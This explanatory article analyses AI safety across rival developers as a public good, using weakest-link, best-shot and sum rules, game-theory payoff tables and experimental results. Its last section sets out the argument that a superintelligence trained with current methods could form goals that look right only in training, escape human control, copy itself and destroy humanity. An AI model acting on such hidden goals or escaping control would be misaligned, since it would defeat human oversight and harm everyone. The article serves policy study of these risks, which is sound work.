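# Does AI safety depend on the most careful developer or the least careful one? Weakest-link and best-shot structure in the AI race

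## How separate precautions combine into shared safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. Each company decides for itself how long to test a new system, how well to protect it from theft and how soon to release it, while governments push or restrain the companies on their own territory. The worst disasters that researchers worry about, such as an AI system slipping out of human control or helping somebody start an epidemic, would hurt people everywhere, including rival developers, so these separate decisions combine into one level of risk that everyone shares.

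People disagree about how developers' separate decisions about precautions combine to produce the overall danger. The least careful developer may set the level of safety for everyone. A careful developer with a large enough lead might be able to protect the rest, or only the care of whoever finishes first may matter. Each developer may also add its own share of risk. The answer affects whose caution is worth paying for, and whether a developer or country benefits from expensive precautions when its rivals take none. Economists began to develop terms for such questions in the 1980s, with flood defences in mind.

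### Public goods and externalities

In economics, a public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from enjoying. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, gives star-gazing as an example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and if a town dims its lights, everyone nearby sees better. People benefit from a public good even if they don't contribute to it, so each has a reason to leave the contributing to others, which economists call free riding. A state can get around this at home by taxing its citizens, but there is no world government to tax states, so Barrett concludes that the supply of public goods between countries has to depend on voluntary agreement.

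Freedom from an AI disaster fits the definition of a public good well. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, argued that markets may supply too little AI safety. A company pays for its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit.

The same problem can be described as an externality, an effect of one actor's decision on others who had no part in it and whom no market compensates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's reasons to invest in preventing them. Other AI developers are among those third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the industry, with most of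 the losses falling on its competitors, and predicts that developers will take far less care than would be efficient. It draws a comparison with Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania.

Neither concept determines how much one developer's extra care benefits everyone else. That depends on the composition rule, which converts each actor's effort into the level of safety they all share. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this rule the "social composition function". Sandler (2006) applied the idea to military alliances, counter-terrorism and weapons proliferation, and found that changing the rule can profoundly change the policy conclusions.

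### Hirshleifer's island

In 1983 Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, threatened by a rising sea. Each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea comes over the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected. An owner gains no extra protection by building higher than the lowest of their neighbours' dykes.

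The island illustrates one of three basic rules. Write x1, x2, …, xn for the efforts of n actors and X for the level of safety they share:

- Sum rule: X = x1 + x2 + … + xn
- Weakest-link rule: X = min(x1, x2, …, xn), the lowest individual effort
- Best-shot rule: X = max(x1, x2, …, xn), the highest individual effort

If three actors make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, their shared level of safety is 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with the defence of a city. Under the sum rule, the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the combined work of all the builders. Under the weakest-link rule, it has a wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, it has several walls, and only the highest matters. Varian also lets effort raise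 the probability of a successful defence instead of guaranteeing one. This version is more useful for AI, because nobody can measure safety the way they can measure the height of a wall.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out a flaw in Hirshleifer's own example. A nervous owner can run a dyke around all of their land, including the inland boundary, and stay dry whatever the neighbours do. On a square island split evenly between two people, this dyke would be as long as three sides of the island, while protecting the coast alone would take two. That is expensive but perhaps worth it. The objection applies well beyond dykes, because the least careful actor decides everybody's safety only if the more careful ones have no way to protect themselves separately.

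### Weaker links and better shots

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that most international problems follow softer versions of the pure minimum and maximum rules. With a weaker-link good, extra effort helps most when it comes from the actor doing least, somewhat less when it comes from the next-lowest, and so on. In pest control, for example, a farm region that sprays more than its neighbours gets some benefit from the extra spraying, but less than it would get if the neighbours caught up. With a better-shot good, extra effort helps most when it comes from the leading contributor, and less when it comes from those further behind. For example, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed a polio vaccine, and the second-best one still did some good.

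Arce and Sandler use numerical cases to show that the distribution of effort can affect the benefit even when the total is fixed. Two countries supply two units of effort between them. In one of their weaker-link cases, each country gets a benefit of 4 if each supplies one unit, and 3 if one country supplies both. In their better-shot case, the even split yields 6 and the uneven one 7.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the intermediate cases as a weighted sum, in which efforts are ranked from smallest to largest and each is multiplied by a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall gradually give something in between. For example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give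 2 + 2.5 + 1.8 = 6.3.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one formula. Leaving aside the weights they allow for individual contributors, it is

X = (x1^r + x2^r + … + xn^r)^(1/r)

where r is a number that sets how strongly the extremes count. At r = 1 the formula is the plain sum. As r grows very large it approaches the maximum, and as r becomes very negative it approaches the minimum. The approach is quick. For efforts of 2, 5 and 9, setting r to 10 already gives 9.00, and setting it to −10 gives 2.00. So the question "weakest link or best shot?" has a continuum of possible answers, and a real problem may sit anywhere along it.

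### Barrett's five types

Barrett used these rules to build a practical classification of global public goods, most fully in the 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, describes its core as a spectrum from goods one country can supply alone to goods that every country must help supply.

Barrett's "single best effort" goods, which follow the best-shot rule, are at one end. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, one capable country could deflect it on behalf of everyone, and would have ample reason to. Weakest-link goods are at the other end. The standard example is the eradication of smallpox, since a disease that survives in any country can spread back to the rest. According to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still be around if health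 workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people nearby. Aggregate-effort goods, which follow the sum rule, are in the middle. The climate, for example, responds to total emissions, wherever they come from, so those of a small emitter like Monaco make no noticeable difference.

The remaining two types fit the spectrum less neatly. A coordination good arises when countries do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road. Sweden changed sides in 1967 to match its neighbours. Mutual restraint is a shared benefit that exists only while everyone who could do something refrains from doing it. Barrett's examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons and the ban on testing them.

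Mutual restraint resembles a weakest-link problem because one violator can end the benefit for all, but it requires actors to refrain from something rather than complete a task. Some poor countries needed money from abroad to eliminate smallpox, while no country needs financial help to leave its nuclear weapons unused. Barrett's table, reproduced in AI Impacts (2016), accordingly lists no financing requirement for mutual restraint, though it does list enforcement as a difficulty. An actor who breaks a mutual restraint has usually chosen to, whereas one who fails at a weakest-link task may be willing but lack the money to succeed.

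### Three developers

An example with invented numbers shows how much shared safety depends on the rule for combining precautions. Suppose three companies are building similar AI systems. Given their precautions, one has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, another has a 5 percent chance, and the third has a 30 percent chance.

If shared safety depends on the least careful developer, the shared risk is 30 percent. If it depends on the most careful one, the risk is 1 percent, but this requires that developer's work to protect everyone, perhaps because the others adopt its methods or because its system can block the damage their systems would do. Under the first-finisher rule, where shared safety equals the care taken by whoever builds the decisive system first, the risk is 1, 5 or 30 percent depending on who wins. An observer who thought the three equally likely to win would put the risk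 at 12 percent, the average of those figures.

The remaining possibility is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that every frontier developer adds to and that harms all of them. If each of the three developers can independently cause a disaster, the world is safe only if none of them does. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.66, which leaves a risk of about 34 percent. This is a form of the sum rule, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On that scale, the developer with a 30 percent risk accounts for about 85 percent of the total hazard.

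Now suppose one developer at a time takes an extra precaution that halves its own chance of causing a disaster. The table gives the shared risk, in percent, before and after.

| Rule | No extra precaution | 1 percent developer halves its risk | 5 percent developer halves its risk | 30 percent developer halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Best shot | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
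| Shared hazard (independent) | 34.2 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 20.1 |
| First finisher | 1, 5 or 30 | 0.5, 5 or 30 | 1, 2.5 or 30 | 1, 5 or 15 |

Under the weakest-link rule, only the 30 percent developer's precaution helps, and under the best-shot rule, only the 1 percent developer's does. With a shared hazard, all three developers' precautions help, but by very unequal amounts, mostly because some developers have much more risk left to remove than others. Removing one percentage point of a developer's own risk has a fairly similar effect at each company, lowering the shared risk by 0.67 points at the safest and 0.94 points at the most dangerous. Under the first-finisher rule, a precaution helps only if the eventual winner took it, and a precaution that takes time may change who wins.

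With three such unequal developers, the weakest-link rule and the shared hazard give similar risks, 30 percent and 34 percent. The gap between them depends on how much the developers' failures overlap. If the safer companies failed only when the 30 percent developer also failed, the combined risk would be exactly 30 percent; if no two developers ever failed together, it would be 36 percent. The results diverge quickly as the number of developers grows. Twenty companies with a 5 percent chance of failure each produce a shared risk of 5 percent under the weakest-link rule and 64 percent if they fail independently. New entrants that are no worse than the worst existing company therefore add no risk under the weakest-link rule, but they can still raise it under a shared hazard.

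### Three things called safety

The example gives each developer one number for safety, but "safety" covers at least three things, which may combine in different ways.

Safety depends partly on knowledge of how to build AI safely, such as a method for checking what a system will do before its release. Once published, this knowledge is close to a pure public good. Safety also depends on the precautions developers actually apply, meaning the tests they run and the safeguards they install and maintain. Developers can have the knowledge without applying it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert agreement on what safety research should tackle, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In the example, the 1 percent developer may have published everything it knows, while the 30 percent developer has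 read it all but stays at 30 percent because the safeguards cost money and cause delays.

Restraint in speed is a separate matter, because a developer can take every known precaution and still advance capabilities faster than anyone learns to control them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models safety effort and research speed as separate quantities. When every lab in the model must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, racing labs raise the share they devote to research from 50 percent to 75 percent, the most the constraint allows. The risk of catastrophe still falls, but in variants where safety work is more effective, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gained. These results come from a calibrated model, and no one has observed real labs doing this, but they show that a rule requiring precautions does not necessarily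 limit speed.

Two attempts to classify AI safety have produced mixed answers for this sort of reason. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Barrett's types to a scenario in which governments lead the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. It classed the technical problems of control, taken in isolation, as single best effort, like asteroid defence, because some country would probably make a serious attempt at them if there were no race. It classed the political side as mutual restraint, because governments would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for themselves, and fear that a rival might seize them could start a race that sacrifices safety to speed. The essay distinguished this scenario from the industry-led development of its day. Companies still lead a decade later, so its account of motives needs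 some adjustment, since a company racing for market share has somewhat different motives from a state racing for security.

Blomquist and colleagues divide the field differently. They classify breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) and in robustness as best-shot. They classify shared standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort, because these need broad participation and because developers might otherwise move to places with looser rules. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link, they argue, because unsafe development in any jurisdiction could endanger the others. Their breakdown does not include mutual restraint.

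Both classifications treat knowledge as a best shot, and the case for this is good, with one serious qualification. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety research often improves capabilities as well. A better understanding of a model's inner workings can help people oversee it, but it can also help them build something more powerful. A government or company that fears its rivals may therefore keep its best results to itself, where they don't protect anyone else.

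The dispute is hardest to settle by classification when it concerns applied precautions. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, note that problems of this kind depend on whether one actor or some combination of actors determines the outcome, which is uncertain for precautions. Blomquist and colleagues' weakest-link label is right if damage from a careless developer spreads and nobody can contain it, but wrong if a careful developer could contain it, for the same reason that Brooks's nervous landowner stays dry.

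## What each rule does to the incentive to cooperate

The composition rule also determines how much a developer gains from its own caution. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes the rules easy to compare. Suppose two developers each decide whether to take a precaution. Full safety is worth 4 to each of them. A developer that takes the precaution gives up speed, money or performance worth 3, and this loss is called the safety cost.

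In this example, each precaution supplies half of full safety under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody is safe unless both developers take the precaution. Under the best-shot rule, one developer's precaution protects both. The table shows one developer's payoff, which is the value of the shared safety minus what that developer spent. The same payoffs apply to the rival.

| Rule | Both take it | Only this developer takes it | Only the rival takes it | Neither takes it |
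|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Under the sum rule, a developer whose rival takes the precaution gets 1 by taking it too and 2 by skipping it. If the rival skips it, the developer gets −1 by taking it and 0 by skipping it. Skipping is better for the developer in both cases, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which both skip the precaution and each get 0, although each would get 1 if both took it.

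Under the weakest-link rule, a developer does best by matching its rival. Taking the precaution gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if the rival takes it, and −3 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and not otherwise. It is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them help, but can each catch a rabbit alone.

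The best-shot rule rewards doing the opposite of the rival. If the rival pays for the precaution, skipping it gives 4 instead of 1, and if the rival doesn't, paying gives 1 instead of 0. Each developer would like to wait for the other to pay, and if both wait, nobody is protected. The game resembles chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. (In textbook chicken, swerving together is better than swerving alone. Here a second precaution is simply wasted.)

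Each game needs a different remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two developers need some way to punish cheating, because each would gain by breaking an agreement even if the other kept it. In an assurance game, each developer needs only good evidence that the other will take the precaution. In chicken, they have to settle which of them will take it.

The rule alone doesn't determine the incentives. If the precaution cost 1 instead of 3, the half of full safety it provides would be worth more than its cost, and both developers would take it under the sum rule without any agreement. Incentives are even harder to predict under the softer rules. Arce and Sandler give two weaker-link examples in which two countries can each supply zero, one or two units of effort. In the first, extra effort keeps most of its value, and both countries supplying two units is a stable outcome. In the second, the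 benefits of extra effort fall off faster, and the only stable outcomes have one country supplying one unit and the other none, though both would be better off if each supplied two. So a problem can be fairly close to the weakest-link rule and still tempt people to free ride.

### Why matching the minimum is stable

Most precautions come in degrees, such as weeks of testing or layers of security. The standard weakest-link game allows for this with a simple payoff:

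payoff = benefit × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort

Suppose the benefit is 2 per unit of minimum effort, efforts run from 1 to 7, and the lowest effort among the other developers is 4. A developer that also chooses 4 gets 2 × 4 − 4 = 4. If it chooses 5, the minimum stays at 4 and its payoff falls to 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. If it chooses 3, the minimum falls to 3 and its payoff is again lower, at 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. The developer therefore does best by matching the lowest effort among the others.

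The same is true at every level. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing course alone, and this game has seven, one for each effort that everyone might choose together. Each player gets 7 if everyone chooses 7, but only 1 if everyone chooses 1. The argument requires a benefit greater than 1, since otherwise players would always save at least as much as they lost by cutting effort.

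Cornes and Hartley prove a general version. When effort can take any value, every level shared by all players is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level that the least interested player would choose for itself. Hirshleifer thought people would naturally settle on the best of these equilibria, but Cornes and Hartley point out that experiments have not supported this. They also give a theoretical reason to doubt it. If effort above the minimum counts even slightly, the game has only one equilibrium. As that extra effort counts for less and less, the equilibrium usually approaches one that is worse than the best equilibrium under the original rule.

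### Unequal developers, and when a subsidy pays

Varian also examined developers who, unlike those considered so far, differ in how much they value safety and in what it costs them. He found that the outcome depends on their ratios of benefit to cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the developer with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, assuming the group reaches its best equilibrium. Under the best-shot rule, the developer with the highest ratio sets the level of safety, and the others contribute nothing. Varian's sum rule gives the same result as best shot, because in this model one more unit of effort is worth the same whoever supplies it.

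As an invented example, suppose that effort x gives a chance of x/(1 + x) of avoiding a disaster and that each unit of effort costs 1. Developer A values avoiding the disaster at 4, and developer B values it at 25. Acting alone, A would supply 1 unit and B would supply 4, because any further effort would not be worth its cost. Under the weakest-link rule, B has no reason to supply more than A's 1 unit, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 50 percent. Under the best-shot rule, B supplies its 4 units, A supplies none, and the chance is 80 percent.

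Varian treats the best-shot result as obvious, but it holds only if the two actors differ enough in how much they value safety. If A valued safety at 16, it would supply 3 units on its own, giving a 75 percent chance. B would then be better off supplying nothing and accepting that chance than supplying 4 units to raise it to 80 percent. Either developer could end up being the one that supplies safety, so this is again a game of chicken.

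The weakest-link case also shows when it makes sense to pay the least careful actor. If A and B both raised their effort to 3, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 50 to 75 percent. A would be worse off by 1, because it doesn't value safety enough to want that much effort, while B would be better off by 4.25. Both would therefore gain if B paid A an amount between 1 and 4.25 on condition that A makes the effort. An unconditional gift would not work, since A would keep the money and leave its effort at 1.

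Such a subsidy is worthwhile only while the recipient is holding everyone back. Once A has caught up with the next-weakest developer, further payments to A don't improve safety unless that developer improves too. Under the best-shot rule, paying A to improve is a waste from the start, although Cornes and Hartley note that payments can sometimes help there too, by settling who does the work.

Reliability also depends on the number of actors. Varian imagined drawing them at random from a population in which some find effort easier than others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort easy, which makes it more reliable under the sum rule. It is also more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard, which makes it less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

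Legal liability, a duty to pay for the harm one causes, also works differently under the two rules. Under the sum rule, the law can make the actor with the cheapest precautions pay for everyone's losses. Under the weakest-link rule, Varian finds that this strict liability is generally not enough, because everyone's effort is needed and a party that expects full compensation for any disaster has no reason to spend money preventing one. A negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if it fell below a set standard of care, can work better. The standard also gives everyone the same equilibrium to aim for, out of the many possible.

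The order of moves also matters. In Varian's weakest-link game, if one actor moves first and the other sees its choice, they reach the best equilibrium, because the first knows that the second will match its effort up to the second's own preferred level. Under the sum rule, moving in turn leads to the same reliability as moving simultaneously, or less, because the first actor may do nothing and leave all the effort to the other.

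### What people do in the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested all three rules. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When subjects moved one after another, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules. When they chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

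Later experiments showed how badly simultaneous choice can go. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) describes in detail the design and results of the best-known one, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. After every round they learned the lowest number anyone had chosen. The payoff was the formula above with a benefit of 2, in units of ten cents, plus a fixed 60 cents to keep earnings positive. If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. Choosing 1 guaranteed 70 cents, while choosing 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

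Cooperation collapsed even though it was in everybody's interest. The students' choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 percent chose the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96 percent chose the highest. When effort became costly again, 84 percent chose the lowest within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, since they changed their choices when the payoffs changed, but they didn't trust everyone else to choose high effort.

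Pairs did much better if they stayed together. Among fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90 percent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. In pairs that changed every round, effort drifted without a clear trend, so having only one partner was not enough to bring students to the highest effort.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member has to be more reliable. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to choose one of those two numbers. Choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50 percent. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50 percent likely to choose 7. With 15 others who decide independently, each has to be about 95.5 percent likely to do so. On the same assumptions, a developer with five rivals would need each to be about 87 percent reliable. Frontier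 AI has few developers and they face each other repeatedly, which should help, but relying on five rivals is still much harder than relying on one.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, explain the collapse in a similar way. In their model, players occasionally make mistakes and expect others to do so too, but the more a player would lose from a mistake, the less likely it is. Even when players are only slightly sensitive to what they stand to lose, they choose 1 with a probability above 99 percent. In a large group, playing safe is a reasonable response to the chance that somebody will make a mistake.

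#### Uncertainty about how much is enough

Unlike the students in Texas, who knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve, AI developers don't know how much precaution would prevent a disaster. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested this kind of uncertainty with university students in Vienna, who played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and everyone in a group lost €15 if the group failed to reach a threshold. The weakest-link rule required every member to reach the threshold individually, while the sum rule counted only the group's total. Before contributing, the students exchanged nonbinding pledges.

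When students knew that the weakest-link threshold was 15 tokens each, 90 percent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay somewhere between 10 and 20, the average chance of success was 15 percent. Narrowing the range to between 14 and 16 raised that chance to only 46 percent. Under the sum rule, the success rate was 60 percent with a known threshold, 50 percent with a wide range and 74 percent with a narrow one, and these differences were not statistically significant.

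Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution, but it did change how a few people behaved. With the wide range, 5 percent of students contributed nothing, and 40 percent of groups were certain to fail because at least one member had given less than the lowest possible threshold. The other members could partly make up for people who gave too little only under the sum rule.

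Theory alone would suggest the reverse. In the standard analysis, wide uncertainty removes the cooperative equilibrium under the sum rule, because no individual makes much difference to the result, but leaves a range of cooperative equilibria under the weakest-link rule. Earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg did find the predicted collapse under the sum rule, with success falling from 80 percent to 7 percent. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their subjects kept their pledges more often, though they can't fully explain the difference. Each version of the experiment had only eight to ten groups, so the contrast between the two rules is less certain than the very large damage that uncertainty did under the weakest-link rule.

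#### What restores high effort

Communication helped a great deal. Before the pledges, the same students had played a round without exchanging messages or learning the result. In that round, the success rate under the weakest-link rule was 30 percent with a known threshold and 2 percent with a widely uncertain one. Pledges tripled the first rate but raised the second to only 15 percent. Communication seems to work best when people can see exactly what they should promise.

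A formal way to act together helps more than talk does, because it can remove the risk of being the only one to make an effort. In an experiment that Caparrós and Finus describe, players with the Texas payoffs could first form a team, which required everyone who wanted to join to confirm. Each member then proposed an effort level, and the lowest proposal automatically applied to the whole team. Members could safely propose 7 because they would never have to work harder than their teammates, although players outside the team could still choose less. Players confirmed their teams 90 percent of the time, and the lowest effort was typically between 4 and 7. Without teams, the lowest effort quickly fell close to 1.

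*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) gives a related theoretical result. If each player can make a binding promise to match the lowest effort among the others, no player risks making a high effort while another does little. Everyone could also keep these promises by making the lowest effort, but the model rules this out by assuming that players judge a set of promises by the best result it allows. The intended application is investments held in escrow, which a computer program releases automatically. A developer can't put its safety testing in escrow, so matching would depend on rivals being able to check what testing it had done.

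Letting members choose their partners can work even better. Caparrós and Finus report that groups in an experiment by Riedl and colleagues could reach the best outcome when members were able to exclude others. But exclusion has to protect the group from harm caused by the excluded member, as well as deny that member the group's benefits. A group of AI companies could expel a careless member from its meetings and still suffer if that company's system caused a global disaster.

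### Agreements that nobody is forced to keep

An experimenter can enforce the decisions of laboratory teams, but sovereign states have no such enforcer, so an agreement between them lasts only if each member prefers staying in to leaving. Caparrós and Finus model such agreements in two steps in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (working paper 2016, final version 2020). Each actor first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while outsiders choose for themselves. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

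If all the actors are alike and can settle on their best equilibrium, they don't need an agreement, because they all prefer the same level of effort. If they differ and cannot pay one another, an agreement that raises shared safety is never stable, because it would have to include the actor who wants the least effort, and that actor would be better off outside it. In the earlier example, B would like A to join an agreement to raise effort to 3, but A would lose 1 by joining.

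Payments change the result. The scheme that Caparrós and Finus study gives each member what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of whatever the agreement adds. With these payments, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the shared level. For example, an agreement between A and B alone creates a net gain of 3.25, and if either leaves, both return to the original 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Under the sum rule, stable agreements tend to be small, because outsiders cut their effort as members raise theirs.

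Conditions are most favourable to a stable agreement when most actors want moderate effort and one or two want far more. Those one or two have good reason to pay the others to stay in, and a single such actor can be enough to hold together an agreement that includes everyone. However, Caparrós and Finus find that the distributions most favourable to stability tend to be those where cooperation would add less.

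Applied to AI, the theory implies that the most safety-conscious developers, or their governments, should pay the less careful ones to take precautions. That makes sense when a company or country would take a precaution but can't afford it. It is harder to imagine between direct competitors, because the recipient can spend the money it saves on safety on faster research, and the payer may end up financing a rival's attempt to overtake it.

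### When carelessness wins a lead

The plain weakest-link game leaves out the competition between developers. A landowner on Hirshleifer's island who builds a low dyke saves some money but doesn't win the neighbours' land, whereas an AI developer that skips a precaution may release its system earlier, attract customers and investment, and perhaps gain a lasting lead.

With such a prize added to the weakest-link game from the start of the section, a developer that skips the precaution while its rival takes it gains a lead worth 2, and the rival loses 2.

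| Weakest-link game | Both take it | Only this developer takes it | Only the rival takes it | Neither takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead worth 2 | 1 | −5 | 2 | 0 |

Without the prize, a developer that expects its rival to be careful gets 1 by being careful too and 0 by skipping the precaution. With the prize, it gets 2 by skipping. If the rival is careless, skipping is still better, because the developer gets 0 instead of −5. Both developers therefore skip, although both would be better off if neither did. The prize has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though shared safety still depends entirely on the least careful developer.

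In this example, any prize larger than 1 has that effect. In general, the prize must exceed the value of shared safety minus the safety cost. A developer that is very afraid of a disaster is harder to tempt, because it values safety more and values a lead less if a disaster is likely to destroy that lead. Cheaper precautions also make a developer harder to tempt, because they raise the prize needed.

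The temptation to cut care can be stronger when effort comes in degrees. In the game with efforts from 1 to 7, two developers at 7 each get 7. One that drops to 6 loses only 1, so it comes out ahead if being slightly less careful wins a lead worth 2. The other then has a reason to drop to 5, and so on until both are at 1 and get 1 each. Each has then lost 6, much more than the lead is worth. This depends on a small cut in care winning the whole lead. If the lead grows only gradually as care falls, a developer is tempted to drop another level only if doing so gains it more than 1.

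A prize can also remove the incentive to protect everyone in the best-shot game. A developer that provides this protection gets a payoff of 1. If doing so also means losing a lead worth 2, its payoff falls to −1, and it would do better to leave everyone unprotected. A careful developer that could protect the world may therefore choose not to.

The experiments with weakest-link payoffs had no such prize. Their subjects failed in large groups even though nobody could profit from another's caution, so the results are probably too optimistic for a competitive industry. The remedies that worked in those experiments may also be much less effective there. In an assurance game, a developer convinced of its rival's caution does best to match it, but once the prize is large enough, the developer can get ahead by cutting corners instead. To make matching worthwhile again in the table above, the penalty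 for being the only developer to skip the precaution would have to be greater than 1, or the lead would have to shrink to less than 1.

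## The case that the least careful developer decides

A developer that skips a precaution to win a lead can do its rivals far more harm than taking their customers. If its system escapes human control, the damage could reach people who never used it and companies that were careful throughout. The argument that the least careful developer determines everyone's safety starts from this possibility:

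1. A sufficiently capable AI system that nobody controls would harm everyone, wherever somebody built it.
2. The care that other developers take with their own systems would not stop it.
3. The danger to everyone therefore depends on the least careful actor able to build such a system.

This is the weakest-link rule with one restriction, since it counts only the actors who are able to build the system.

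### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an extreme version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book's central claim is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and knowledge, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

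Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will act in a new situation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the book's comparison with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Training an AI system to be helpful might likewise produce goals that look right only in training conditions. A superintelligence with such goals could destroy people without hating them, just as humans destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict, because it could think much faster than people and copy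 itself within minutes.

This argument applies to any builder. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a joint international project to a team of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. So in their view the caution that counts is deciding not to build a superintelligence, and how carefully a developer tests one hardly matters. In Barrett's classification, that decision is mutual restraint.

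One developer's restraint therefore achieves little by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* that if OpenAI shut down, other companies would carry on. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that stopping American companies would not be enough if others could still build superintelligence abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, reach the same conclusion in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if American companies paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

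Yudkowsky and Soares still think that any government that understood the danger would want to cooperate, because nobody gains from building something that kills them. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they concede, though, that a reckless leader might go ahead if they saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

Suppose the leader values success at W and counts the disaster as a loss of L. With a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of disaster, building looks worthwhile if 0.95 × W is greater than 0.05 × L, so only a loss more than 19 times the size of the prize would deter the leader. With the odds reversed, the prize would have to be more than 19 times the size of the loss for building to look worthwhile. Persuading a government that the danger is real can therefore deter it as a penalty would. For governments that remain unconvinced,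 Yudkowsky and Soares rely on pressure from other governments and, as a last resort, military force.

A halt is difficult because every capable actor has to be either persuaded or stopped. Scher and colleagues judge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. Even actors who are worried may not hold back if they doubt that others will, because holding back gives up the prize and saves nobody if someone else builds the system anyway. For those who accept the weakest-link argument, restraint is therefore an assurance game. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

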